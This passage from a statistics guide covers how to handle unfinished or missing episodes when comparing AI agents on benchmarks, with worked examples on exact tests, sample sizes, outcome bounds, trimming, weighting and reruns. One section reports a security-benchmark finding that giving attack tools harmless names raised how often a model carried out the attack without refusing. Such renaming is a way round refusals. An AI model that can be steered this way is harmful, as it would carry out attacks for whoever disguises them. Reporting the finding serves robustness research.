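| Standard error | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 95% interval | −10.3 to +0.3 | −5.3 to +8.7 |
| Exact *p*-value | 0.10 | 0.81 |

Excluding 82 pairs makes the interval about a third wider. In 70 of those pairs neither condition succeeded, so removing them doesn't affect the exact test. In the other 12 only A succeeded, and removing them raises the *p*-value from 0.10 to 0.81. The higher *p*-value doesn't show that A and B are equally good, because the interval includes both a 5-point deficit and an 8-point lead for B.

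With few discordant pairs, only a lopsided split can be significant. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on authorization, reports the required gap for each possible number of discordant pairs among its 45 paired scenarios. The same coin-toss calculation gives these thresholds:

| Discordant pairs | Least uneven split with exact *p* below 0.05 | Lead in tasks | Lead as a share of 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
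| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 | 13 points |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 8 | 18 points |
| 18 | 14 to 4 | 10 | 22 points |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 12 | 27 points |

In the 200-task example, the launched pairs split 20 to 10, one pair short of the threshold.

Because of the six-to-zero minimum noted earlier, a lead of fewer than six tasks is never significant, however many tasks there are. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that six tasks are 10 points in its own comparison of 60 tasks. If exclusion removed 41% of those tasks, as in the example, 35 would remain and the smallest lead that could be significant would rise to 17 points.

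The chi-square approximation commonly used for McNemar's test hides this problem. For a five-to-zero split, it gives *p* = 0.025 without a continuity correction, while the exact test gives *p* = 0.0625. *NeutronGym* uses the exact test throughout for this reason.

Many benchmarks have few tasks on which the conditions could differ. Nguyen ran each of the five versions four times on 231 software repair tasks, for 4,620 runs in total. The versions never solved 135 of the tasks and always solved another 13. All the differences between versions came from the remaining 83 tasks, 36% of the panel. Excluding a task therefore removes evidence about which version is better only if it is one of these 83.

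The versions also differed in how often they ran out of time. Each run had a limit of five minutes:

| Version | Runs unsolved at the limit, of 924 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 17 | 1.8% |
| Different label on tool results | 20 | 2.2% |
| No summaries of long histories | 17 | 1.8% |
| Earlier reasoning removed | 106 | 11.5% |
| Different prompt template | 19 | 2.1% |

When these runs were counted as failures, the solve rate of the version without its earlier reasoning was 2.1 points lower than the reference (*p* = 0.11). When Nguyen treated them as missing in both versions, the gap shrank to 1.25 points (*p* = 0.34). Neither difference is significant, but the change is in the direction expected from the previous section, with exclusion favoring the slower version.

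### Planning how many tasks to launch

The evaluator can estimate the number of complete pairs needed from the share of pairs expected to be discordant, *ψ*, and the smallest difference worth detecting, *d*:

*n* = [ *z*<sub>α</sub>√*ψ* + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*ψ* − *d*²) ]² / *d*².

For a two-sided test at 5%, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is *d*, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84. The formula's first term accounts for noise when there is no true difference, and the second for noise when the difference is *d*. With *ψ* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.05, the formula gives 469 complete pairs. If 59% of pairs are complete, as in the example, the evaluator has to launch 795.

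The discordant share matters as much as the survival rate. These numbers are for a difference of 5 points:

| Discordant share | Complete pairs needed | To launch if 81% survive | To launch if 59% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 155 | 192 | 263 |
| 15% | 469 | 580 | 795 |
| 30% | 940 | 1,161 | 1,594 |

By the same approximation, 200 complete pairs would give a 45% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference at a discordant share of 15%, and 118 pairs would give a 29% chance. Kotawala expresses this as the ratio of available to required pairs, which is 0.43 for 200 pairs and 0.25 for 118. A ratio below 1 means the comparison is too small for the difference being tested.

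If the number of tasks is already fixed, the evaluator can solve for the smallest detectable difference instead. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* uses a slightly simpler approximation, which gives this difference as 2.80 × √(*ψ*/*n*) at 80% power. In the example, that is 7.7 points on all 200 pairs and 10.1 points on the 118 retained pairs. A smaller difference can still be significant, but the test will miss it more often.

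A pilot can supply both the survival rate and the discordant share. The evaluator should measure the discordant share among the pairs that survive exclusion, because the excluded tasks may be unusually hard. In the example, the discordant share happens to be nearly the same before exclusion (15.0%) and after (15.3%). The target *d* must also be the difference that the analysis will report. A sample size planned to detect a 5-point all-launched difference may not be adequate for the both-finished difference, which may be smaller or have the opposite sign.

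Showing that two conditions are about equally good usually takes more data than finding a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) asks how many questions an evaluator needs to show that a compressed model matches the original within a margin *m*. The test requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −*m* and +*m*. If the true difference is zero, the number of pairs for 80% power is

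*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *ψ* / *m*².

With a discordant share of 15% and a margin of 2 points, the evaluator needs 2,319 pairs after exclusion, which means launching 3,931 if 59% survive. In the example, the 90% interval after exclusion runs from −4.2 to +7.6 points, so the evaluator could not claim that the two conditions are even within 5 points of each other.

### More tasks do not remove the bias

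Launching more tasks makes up for lost precision but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose the evaluator repeats the example on larger benchmarks and gets the same proportions each time:

| Tasks launched | 95% interval after pair exclusion | 95% interval for all launched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −5.3 to +8.7 | −10.3 to +0.3 |
| 2,000 | −0.5 to +3.9 | −6.7 to −3.3 |
| 20,000 | +1.0 to +2.4 | −5.5 to −4.5 |

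With 20,000 tasks, both differences are clearly significant and point in opposite directions. Each interval is correct for its own estimand. But if the evaluator wants to know which condition solves more tasks under the cap, the relevant difference is −5.0. Adding tasks makes the pair-exclusion estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias for that question.

If the proportions in the example were the true probabilities, a nominal 95% interval computed after pair exclusion would contain −5.0 only about 54% of the time even with 200 tasks, and almost never with 2,000. Collecting more data is therefore a poor response to doubts about why the episodes went missing.

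### What half-complete pairs can still contribute

If an evaluator has several runs per condition, one missing run need not remove the task. The per-task averages described in the previous section keep a task as long as each condition finishes it at least once, which has probability

(1 − *u*<sup>*r*</sup>)²

if runs go missing independently. With 10% unfinished and three runs per condition, this keeps 99.8% of tasks instead of 53%. Even with 40% unfinished, it keeps 88% instead of 5%.

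In Khatchadourian's study, no task was missing more than two of its six outcomes, so this method would have kept all 90 tasks instead of 77. It also kept 226 of 231 tasks in Nguyen's comparison of the reference with the version without earlier reasoning, when runs unsolved at the time limit counted as missing. Requiring all eight runs to finish would have left about 132 tasks if the missing runs were independent, though probably more in practice because slow runs tend to occur on the same tasks.

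The averages on some tasks will rest on fewer runs and be noisier, and the selection of runs remains uncorrected.

With one run per condition, a half-complete pair has a single finished episode, which experimenters call a singleton. Heß and Schmidt, in *Don't Drop the Singletons*, show how to combine singletons with complete pairs. They assume that outcomes go missing at the same rate *u* in each condition, regardless of the result. Of *n* pairs, *n*(1 − *u*)² are then complete, and each condition has *nu*(1 − *u*) singletons.

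Both groups give an estimate of the same effect. The first estimate is the average difference within complete pairs. The second is the average over one condition's singletons minus the average over the other's. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome and *ρ* the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair. The variances of the two estimates are

*V*<sub>pairs</sub> = 2σ²(1 − *ρ*) / [*n*(1 − *u*)²]

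*V*<sub>singletons</sub> = 2σ² / [*nu*(1 − *u*)].

The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gives complete pairs the weight

*w* = (1 − *u*) / [(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *ρ*)].

When the correlation is 0.5 and 10% of episodes are missing, complete pairs get 95% of the weight in the combined estimate. The variance of this estimate is 2σ²(1 − *ρ*) / [*n*(1 − *u*)(1 − *ρu*)], which is never larger than the variance from complete pairs alone.

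Dividing these formulas by the variance with nothing missing shows how many times more tasks each method needs for the same precision:

| Correlation | Missing | Pair exclusion | One-sided exclusion | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.04 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1.23 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 2.04 | 3.14 | 1.88 |

Under these assumptions, pair exclusion is more precise than one-sided exclusion only if the correlation exceeds 1/(2 − *u*), which is a little over one half. The combined estimate is more precise than both, but its advantage over pair exclusion shrinks as the correlation rises, because singletons add little information when most of the noise comes from differences between tasks.

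Heß and Schmidt measured the gain in power in simulations with 50 pairs. They also simulated groups of four, which some experimenters recommend when they expect losses:

| Missing | Pair exclusion | Combined estimate | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| 15% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| 30% | 60.7% | 71.3% | 68.9% |
| 40% | 50.3% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

The settings of these simulations imply a within-pair correlation of about 0.25. The correlation can be higher for agents on the same task, and Wang's figures for SWE-bench Verified correspond to about 0.5. At 0.5, including singletons reduces the variance by 5% with 10% missing and by 18% with 30% missing, compared with 8% and 24% at 0.25. The gains for agents will therefore often be smaller than in the simulations.

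The calculation is easy to run as a weighted regression with a separate baseline for each complete pair and one shared baseline for all singletons. Each observation from a complete pair gets 1/(1 − *ρ*) times the weight of a singleton. The evaluator can estimate the correlation *ρ* from earlier results on the same tasks, if available, or from the finished pairs.

To test significance, Heß and Schmidt repeatedly swap the condition labels at random within complete pairs and shuffle them among the singletons, keeping the number of singletons per condition fixed. After each shuffle, they recalculate the weights and the estimate. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test has the correct false-alarm rate at any sample size if the change has no effect on any outcome and the condition does not influence which outcomes go missing.

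Caps usually violate that last requirement, as they do in the 200-task example. The singletons would add little there anyway, because A has 52 and B has only 2 to compare them with. The method suits faults that occur at random before the agent starts work. Heß and Schmidt recommend reporting it alongside analyses that make weaker assumptions about what is missing.

### Resampling tasks instead of episodes

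Repeating runs or testing more models on the same tasks adds pairs without adding independent tasks. In the *AGIBenchmark* comparison from the first section, 360 pairs came from fifteen models on the same 24 tasks. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between pairs on the same task, the 360 pairs would carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. A standard error calculated as if all 360 were independent would be about half the correct size.

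A bootstrap by task avoids this error. The evaluator draws a random sample of tasks from the launched set, with replacement, equal in size to the original set. Each drawn task includes all its runs for every model, even those with missing outcomes. The evaluator then applies the exclusion rule, calculates the difference and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these differences. Khatchadourian also kept each task's repeats together, but drew only from the 77 complete tasks, and got an interval from −7.8 to +1.7 points around the estimate of −3.0.

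Tasks can also be clustered. One of Nguyen's modified agents solved 118 of 512 runs, against 97 for the baseline, a gain of 4.1 points. This gain was 2.9 times the standard deviation from rerunning the same agents on the same tasks, so the two agents very probably differ on those 128 tasks. But the tasks came from 19 software repositories, and three repositories with a total of 27 tasks accounted for most of the net gain. A test that treated repositories as the independent units gave a one-sided *p*-value of 0.04. This was above the limit of 0.025 that Nguyen had set, so he did not count the change as an improvement.

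The right unit to resample depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) compared all 8,911 pairs of the 134 entries on a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The two scores were within 5 points of each other in 15.9% of pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gave an interval for that share 1.5 points wide. Resampling tasks widened it to 2.1 points, repositories to 2.4, and leaderboard entries to 4.3. Someone choosing between two specific agents only needs to allow for variation in tasks or repositories. A claim about harnesses or models in general also has to allow for which harnesses or models were sampled.

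Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when few pairs are discordant. Suppose 60 pairs remain after exclusion, and B alone succeeds on 4 tasks and A alone on none. A bootstrap sample omits all four tasks only 1.6% of the time, so the lower end of the 95% interval is above zero and B appears significantly better, even though the exact test gives *p* = 0.125.

For small samples with repeated runs, a sign-flip test is safer. For each task, Nguyen took the number of the four runs that the changed version solved and subtracted the number that the reference solved, which gives a difference from −4 to +4. If the change had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign, so he compared the actual total with the totals from every possible assignment of signs. With one run per condition, this is the same as McNemar's exact test.

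Missing runs weaken that guarantee. If one condition has four finished runs on a task and the other has one, the difference between their averages may not be symmetrically distributed around zero, even when both agents are equally good, so the test is only approximate. Where one condition loses many more runs than the other, the evaluator can avoid this by comparing the same number of randomly chosen finished runs from each condition on each task, though this makes the estimate less precise.

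## Bounding what the missing episodes could change

Counting an unknown outcome as a failure assumes the episode would have failed, and dropping its pair assumes the remaining pairs represent it. An evaluator who trusts neither assumption can leave the outcome unknown and calculate the lowest and highest possible differences between the conditions, called the missing-outcome bounds. The economists Horowitz and Manski derived bounds of this kind for randomized experiments in 2000, without assuming anything about why data are missing.

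### The lowest and highest possible difference

Suppose a provider outage ended all 110 unfinished episodes in the 200-task example, 30 under A and 80 under B. The evaluator fills in the unknown outcomes twice:

1. For the lowest value of B − A, all 80 of B's unknown episodes fail and all 30 of A's succeed. B then has 80 successes and A has 120, a difference of −20 points.
2. For the highest value, all 80 of B's succeed and all 30 of A's fail. B then has 160 successes and A has 90, a difference of +35 points.

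Every other way of filling in the outcomes gives a difference between these two. With *s* known successes and *u* unknown outcomes in each condition, and *N* episodes launched per condition,

lowest = (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>A</sub>) / *N*

highest = (*s*<sub>B</sub> + *u*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) / *N*.

The distance between the lower and upper bounds is the sum of the two missing shares, here 15% + 40% = 55 points. More tasks would not reduce it, because a benchmark ten times as large with the same proportions would also give bounds of −20 and +35 points.

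Statisticians call such a difference partially identified. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines this as being compatible with more than one value given the observed data. Narrowing the range requires more data about the missing episodes or an assumption about them.

According to *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020), analysts of clinical trials almost always fill in missing outcomes in the way least favorable to the new treatment, which gives only one end of the range. For B that end is −20, which is enough to check whether an apparent benefit could be false but leaves out the possibility that B is far better. The paper notes that these bounds apply to the effect of being assigned a treatment, which differs from the effect of taking it if some patients don't. Likewise, if B adds an optional tool, the bounds describe the effect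 of offering the tool, including in episodes where the agent never calls it.

Classifying the endings first can narrow the bounds a great deal. An episode that exhausted a budget under test is a known failure, so only the others need two values:

| Unfinished episodes with unknown outcomes | Lowest B − A | Highest B − A | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: 30 of A's, 80 of B's | −20 | +35 | 55 |
| 10 of A's, 20 of B's | −10 | +5 | 15 |
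| 4 of A's, 8 of B's | −7 | −1 | 6 |
| None | −5 | −5 | 0 |

When every unknown outcome counts as a failure, A leads by 10 successes. B has only eight unknown outcomes, so A would still be ahead if all eight were successes. In general, if the lead calculated this way is larger than the number of unknown outcomes in the trailing condition, the leading condition stays ahead whatever those outcomes were. Unknown outcomes in the leading condition can extend this lead but not reduce it.

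Zhu and colleagues planned bounds of this kind, a range of scores for ungradable episodes, but ended up with no such episodes.

### Two ranges from one banking experiment

The banking experiment by Khatchadourian gives both a confidence interval and missing-outcome bounds, and at first sight they disagree. The agent, run by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, served a bank's customers in an existing simulated environment called τ-Knowledge. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customers. Khatchadourian set aside six of the environment's 97 tasks for development, drew 90 of the remaining 91 at random, and ran each task three times in each of three arms:

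- *Checks only.* The software carried out any action that passed basic checks, such as having valid arguments.
- *Generative gate.* Before an action that would change something, the software also asked DeepSeek whether to allow it, block it or send it for review.
- *Typed-choice gate.* A separate service, Jev, made that decision by picking one of the fixed categories.

Both "block" and "review" stopped the action. The agent could then propose up to two more actions, and a third refusal ended the attempt. If a model reached its output limit without producing anything usable, the episode counted as a failure. Other malformed responses and communication failures left the outcome unknown.

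| Arm | Successes | Failures | Unknown | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 121 | 139 | 10 | 44.8% to 48.5% |
| Generative gate | 81 | 182 | 7 | 30.0% to 32.6% |
| Typed-choice gate | 70 | 193 | 7 | 25.9% to 28.5% |

These ranges do not overlap. Even if all seven unknown episodes under the typed-choice gate had succeeded, it would have had only 77 successes, while the generative gate had at least 81. On the full schedule, the typed-choice gate is between 1.48 and 6.67 percentage points behind.

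The 95% interval for the 77 complete tasks, −7.79 to +1.73 around a deficit of 3.03 points, includes zero, while the bounds exclude it. The two results are compatible because they cover different uncertainties. The bounds hold the 90 tasks and the runs fixed and vary only the 14 unknown outcomes, so they establish which gate did better on this schedule. The interval comes from resampling the complete tasks, so it reflects how the result might differ with another set of tasks, but it leaves out the 13 incomplete ones.

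A claim about new tasks has to allow for both the missing episodes and sampling error. A rough way to do this is to widen the bounds by the sampling margin at each end. If the incomplete tasks vary about as much as the others, the margin for 90 tasks is about 4.4 points and the combined range runs from about −11 to +3. The typed-choice gate did worse on these tasks, but it might not do worse on another set.

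The order of the three arms also held on a subset of 30 tasks with Gemini running the agent. It was less clear on 60 tasks where the agent had to find its own documents by keyword search. There the typed-choice gate had 9 successes and 5 unknown outcomes, and the generative gate had 8 successes and 3 unknown outcomes, so the typed-choice gate's success rate could be anywhere from 3.3 points lower to 10.0 points higher. Of the 21 unknown outcomes across the three arms, 18 came from a 500,000-byte limit on request size. An evaluator who considered that limit part of the test would count those 18 as failures, which would narrow the range of possible differences between the two gates from 13.3 points to at most 5.

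### Rescoring a few failed runs

As a lighter check, many evaluators score the doubtful runs in two or three ways and see whether the conclusion holds. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) studied whether security scores depend on wording. When they gave the attacker's tools harmless names in one benchmark, such as "DNSConfiguration" instead of "DNSPoisoning", the share of usable runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the attack without refusing rose from 20.9% to 34.1%.

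The model produced no usable plan in 22 of 540 runs with the original names (4.1%) and 32 of 540 with the new ones (5.9%). If these runs are dropped, the attack success rate is 13.21 points higher with the new names. The increase is 12.04 points if they are all scored as resisted attacks and 13.89 if they are all scored as successful. These rules treat both conditions alike, so they don't give the extremes. The increase is smallest, at 8.0 points, if the failed runs count as successful attacks under the original names and resisted attacks under the new ones. The reverse gives the largest increase, 18.0 points, so the whole range is well above zero.

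The same study shows that when many runs fail, even the direction of a change can be uncertain. In a diagnostic condition with more specific task instructions, 22.4% of Haiku's runs failed. Dropping them gives a change of −2.2 points compared with the original wording, but the full bounds run from −9.6 to +16.9.

At the other extreme, *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) had one missing outcome among 720 episodes. It compared software repair agents that planned before acting with agents that started work directly. Letting the planner see the problem description raised success by 16.25 points if the missing episode failed and by 16.67 if it succeeded. The missing outcome still ruled out the confirmatory test, because the protocol required valid outcomes for all 1,200 episodes in the campaign. In that episode, the agent had asked for a tool it was not allowed to use, and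 retries did not help. One could reasonably count this as a failure by the agent, which would leave no outcomes missing.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined runs stopped by a time cap. When a coding agent's history grows too long, its harness compacts it by replacing the older part with something shorter. They saved one session just before its first compaction and continued it 35 times under each of three compaction methods. A run counted as a success if the agent carried out the plan it had already chosen. With their own method, TC, 24 runs succeeded, compared with 12 for pi-vcc and 13 for the default summary.

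Nine runs reached the 90-minute cap, and Woolford and Suzuki scored them on the code they had saved by then, as planned. This helped TC slightly, because two of its three capped runs had saved a working solution and none of the other methods' six had. Woolford and Suzuki therefore tried two other ways of scoring the capped runs. When they counted those two TC runs as failures, TC led pi-vcc by 22 to 12. When they counted all seven capped runs that had finished the plan or seemed on course to finish it as successes, TC led by 25 to 14. TC's lead over both rivals stayed significant each time.

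In the full worst case, all three of TC's capped runs would have failed and all four of pi-vcc's would have succeeded. TC would then lead by only 22 to 16, and the test would no longer be significant, with a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.08 under a normal approximation. But this scenario counts two of TC's capped runs as failures even though their solutions already worked. If those two count as successes and only the other capped runs are unknown, the worst case is 24 to 16, with *p* around 0.03.

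| Comparison | Range from the published rescoring | Full bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Karamchandani and colleagues: neutral names minus original names | +12.0 to +13.9 | +8.0 to +18.0 |
| Zhang, Xu and Chen: planner sees the problem minus planner does not | +16.3 to +16.7 | +16.3 to +16.7 |
| Woolford and Suzuki: TC minus pi-vcc | +28.6 to +34.3 | +17.1 to +37.1 |

Rescoring, which applies the same rule to missing outcomes in both conditions, is the same calculation as full bounds when only one outcome is missing. When more are missing, rescoring can make a result look more robust than it is. Full bounds require only the number of successes and unknown outcomes in each condition, so there is little reason to rely on rescoring alone.

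### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

In 1953, the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them as too conservative. *A First Course in Causal Inference* adds that such bounds on treatment effects are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero. For example, knowing only that agent B is somewhere between 20 points worse and 35 points better than agent A gives little help in choosing between them.

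But the textbook is describing ordinary trials, where each person's result under one treatment is always missing, so without further assumptions the bounds for a yes-or-no outcome are always 100 points wide. In a paired comparison of agents, every task has a result under both conditions unless something goes wrong. The two gates in the banking experiment were missing 2.6% of their outcomes, so the bounds were only 5.2 points wide.

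When the bounds are wide, any narrower interval from the same data depends on an assumption. In the 200-task example, pair exclusion gives an interval of −5.3 to +8.7, while the bounds are −20 to +35. The pair-exclusion interval is narrower because it ignores what happened, or would have happened, on the 82 excluded tasks.

The objection is stronger when the extremes are implausible. To reach +35, B would have to succeed on all 80 of its unfinished tasks, although it solved only two thirds of those it finished. An evaluator can rule out such cases with a modest assumption, for example that unfinished episodes would not have succeeded more often than finished ones under the same condition. Capped runs scored lower in *Agents' Last Exam*, which makes this assumption plausible. Under it, B could gain at most about 53 further successes and A about 16, which narrows the bounds to roughly −13 to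 +22.

Another option is to use the pairing and assume that A and B would have had the same result on each of the 28 tasks that neither finished. Those tasks then cancel out, and the bounds become −6 to +21. This assumption is stronger, since those may be the tasks on which B's change matters. Reporting the bounds under each assumption lets the reader see how much it affects the result, which is hard to see from a single estimate.

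### Trimming the condition that finishes more

Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, narrows the bounds by making an assumption about who finishes instead of who succeeds. He applied this method to Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. Applicants were randomly assigned to the program or a control group, but only people with jobs had wages, and the program affected who had a job. Horowitz and Manski's bounds put the program's effect on wages between −75% and +80%. Lee's method gave 4.2% to 4.3% at week 90, even though about 54% of people had no wage. By the end of the four-year follow-up, his estimates ruled out effects below −3.7% or above +11.2%.

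Applied to the 200-task example, the method works as follows:

1. A finished 170 episodes and B finished 120, so A has a surplus of 50.
2. Nobody knows which 50 of A's finished episodes make up the surplus. Removing 50 successes leaves A with 40 successes in 120, or 33.3%. Removing 50 failures leaves 90 in 120, or 75.0%.
3. B has 80 successes in 120, or 66.7%. The difference B − A is therefore between −8.3 and +33.3 points.

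Pair exclusion also removes A's surplus, but it chooses which episodes to remove by task, taking out 12 successes and 40 failures. That is right if the task alone determines whether an episode finishes. Trimming also allows for finishing to depend on how the run was going. In the earlier example of a single task where B hit the cap whenever it would have failed, pair exclusion gave B a false lead of 50 points. Trimming gives a range from 0 to +100, which is wide but includes the true difference of zero.

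The method assumes that switching conditions never makes some episodes finish while stopping others from finishing. Here, that means every episode that finishes under B would also have finished under A. Two tasks finished only under B, which could be chance, since runs vary, but 20 such tasks would cast doubt on this. A change that prevents timeouts but causes crashes probably violates the assumption. Pi, for instance, timed out more often than EvoX but returned far fewer error codes.

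The result also applies only to episodes that would finish under both conditions, so it doesn't show which agent solves more tasks overall. Trimming is most useful for outcomes such as cost, which may have no maximum, because it still gives a finite range when worst-case bounds are infinite.

### Weighting by task features

Weighting gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it needs a stronger assumption. The evaluator groups tasks by features known before the run, such as length or difficulty, and gives more weight to complete pairs from groups where few pairs are complete. Suppose half of the 200 tasks are short and half are long, and the 118 complete pairs divide like this:

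| Tasks | Complete pairs | Only A succeeded | Only B succeeded | B − A | Weight per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 90 | 6 | 4 | −2.2 | 1.11 |
| 100 long | 28 | 2 | 6 | +14.3 | 3.57 |

Each complete pair's weight is one divided by the share of complete pairs in its group. Short and long tasks then count equally, as they do in the benchmark, and the estimate rises from +1.7 to +6.0 points. The standard error rises from 3.6 to 5.2 points because 28 pairs now represent 100 tasks.

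This estimates the uninterrupted difference if, within each group, the incomplete pairs would have looked like the complete ones. The assumption fails if something the evaluator didn't record affects both finishing and success. Baker, Fitzmaurice and colleagues describe this problem for clinical trials in *Simple adjustments for randomized trials with nonrandomly missing or censored outcomes*, and recommend reducing it by including characteristics that predict both finishing and success. Weighting by task features still cannot correct for the selection of runs described earlier.

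Analysts usually assume that data are missing at random given the treatment and the fully recorded characteristics. Imbens and Pizer (2000) show in *The Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Missing Data* that this assumption is inadequate when other characteristics are only partly recorded. An evaluator might face this problem when using estimates of human completion time that the benchmark provides for only some tasks.

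### Finding the tipping point

A tipping-point analysis asks how the missing episodes would have to turn out for the conclusion to change. In the 200-task example, A leads by 10 known successes. The two conditions tie if B's unknown episodes contain exactly 10 more successes than A's:

| Successes among A's 30 unknown episodes | Successes B needs among its 80 for a tie |
|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 10 (12.5%) |
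| 6 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| 15 (50%) | 25 (31%) |
| 30 (100%) | 40 (50%) |

If the unknown episodes would have succeeded at the same rate under both conditions, B wins when that rate is above 20%. The evaluator then has to judge whether a rate that high is likely.

A solved 23% of the tasks that only it finished. If B had solved the same share of all 80 of its unfinished tasks, it would have pulled ahead unless A had solved more than about 28% of its own unfinished tasks. The result is therefore close to its tipping point, and the data don't settle which condition is better.

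Results from other benchmarks can also help if they describe the same kind of stop. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of graded timeouts on Terminal-Bench pass. If the missing episodes in both conditions passed at that rate, A would stay ahead by about 2 points. But that rate is for work as the agent left it when time ran out. Agents interrupted by an outage early in an episode might well have passed more often if they could have continued.

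Tipping points are also useful when nobody knows how many outcomes are wrong. In another part of the study, Khatchadourian ran Gemini 2.0 Flash three times on each of 100 financial cases. On average, 93.7% of a case's runs shared its most common decision, but only 88.7% shared its most common sequence of tool calls. An old software defect could have replaced unreadable decisions with a default answer, and there is no record of how often this happened. In the worst case, 16 replacements among the 300 episodes, or 5.3%, would erase the 5-point gap, and more would reverse it. The gap is therefore trustworthy only if there is some other reason to think such replacements were rare.

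## Longer limits, reruns and time to success

Bounds and weights are applied to the unfinished episodes as they stand. An evaluator who can still run the agents may be able to continue or rerun those episodes. Even without new runs, the log records how long each episode ran without succeeding.

### Raising the cap

The most direct way to test whether a cap explains a difference between conditions is to raise the cap for all of them and see whether the difference changes. Buchanan and colleagues did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, extending the time limits to as much as 32 times the default. They ran the same OpenAI models in two harnesses, OpenAI's own Codex and the benchmark's baseline, Terminus-2. At the default limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher under Codex, and most of that gap disappeared at the longest limit. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

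Most of the default gap therefore came from speed. With Terminus-2, the models could solve nearly as many tasks, but often not in time. In a conference abstract, Buchanan and colleagues call the effect "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound". Speed here covers everything that takes time, including slow servers and failed approaches. The remaining 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini could be a real difference in what the model can do under each harness, or partly noise.

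More time helped some agents more than others. Three smaller open models, Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, solved more tasks as the limit rose but leveled off below the others. At the longest limit, few timeouts remained except for the Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. Testing several time limits helps separate slow agents, whose results keep improving, from agents that cannot solve the remaining tasks.

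Buchanan and colleagues call a fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point". The exact number is arbitrary, but users do have time limits. Someone who needs an answer within the default time would lose about 20 points by running GPT 5.4 under Terminus-2, whatever the reason for the gap. The sweep is more useful for deciding what to do about the gap, because it suggests that a longer limit or a faster service would help as much as a new harness. Such gaps can be smaller for other models. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus-2, a gap of about 5 points.

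Running every episode again under the longer limit is the cleanest method, but it takes a lot of compute, and Buchanan and colleagues could do this for only some of their agents. Resuming the capped episodes from where they stopped takes less compute, and it introduces no bias if the evaluator resumes all of them under both conditions.

Restarting only the capped episodes from the beginning, however, can inflate the success rate, because it gives runs that were going badly a second chance. Suppose B solves a task in 45% of runs, gives a wrong result in 15% and hits the cap in 40%, and that one in eight of the capped runs would have succeeded with more time. Without a cap, B would succeed 50% of the time. Out of 100 runs, the evaluator keeps the 60 that finished and restarts the other 40 with no cap. Half of the restarted runs succeed, which brings the total to 65 successes instead of 50.

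One long run can also give the result for every shorter limit, since the log records when the agent succeeded. This works only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on the limit. An agent told it has ten minutes may plan differently from one told it has five hours.

### Stopping early and naming a winner

Evaluators can save time by stopping a long episode and recording the result that looks likely. In Overgrid, a board game in which AI players compete for territory, many games ran to the turn limit while players kept retaking the same cells. The game's developers tested a rule that ended a game after three such rounds on a nearly full board, comparing 192 games with and without it.

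The rule reduced the number of games that reached the turn limit from 77 to 6, but it ended 111 games early, and the leader it selected matched the result of the full game only 76.6% of the time. Among the 40 of those games that would have ended naturally, the figure was 70.0%. A stricter rule that waited for six rounds matched the full result in all five games it ended, but left 72 at the limit. The developers rejected both rules.

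An evaluator who scores a stopped agent as "on course to succeed" is making the same kind of forecast. The evaluator can check it in the same way, by letting a sample of the stopped episodes continue and counting how often the forecast was right.

### Rerunning until an episode finishes

A rerun seems harmless because it replaces a gap with a result. Suppose, though, that on every task B finishes 60% of the time and succeeds 45% of the time, and the evaluator reruns each unfinished episode until one finishes. The unfinished attempts disappear from the results, and the reported success rate is 45/60, or 75%. Most of the increase comes from the first rerun:

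| Attempts allowed | Reported success | Still unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 6.4% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 0.0% |

If A always finishes and succeeds half the time, it is 5 points ahead of B when each gets one attempt, but 25 points behind when unfinished episodes are rerun without limit.

Whether 75% is the right success rate for B depends on why the episodes stopped. If a cap under test stopped them, B's success rate is 45%. But the same numbers could come from an agent that solves the task 75% of the time, on a server that kills 40% of its episodes before they start, and in that case 75% is right.

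For random faults like these, reruns are better than pair exclusion because they keep every task and weight them equally. They therefore recover the success rates for the whole benchmark as well as the difference between conditions. In the earlier example of two identical agents and a faulty server, pair exclusion correctly showed no difference but put both success rates at 63.3%. Reruns would put both at the correct 50%.

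### Rules for safe reruns

Four rules prevent most of the bias:

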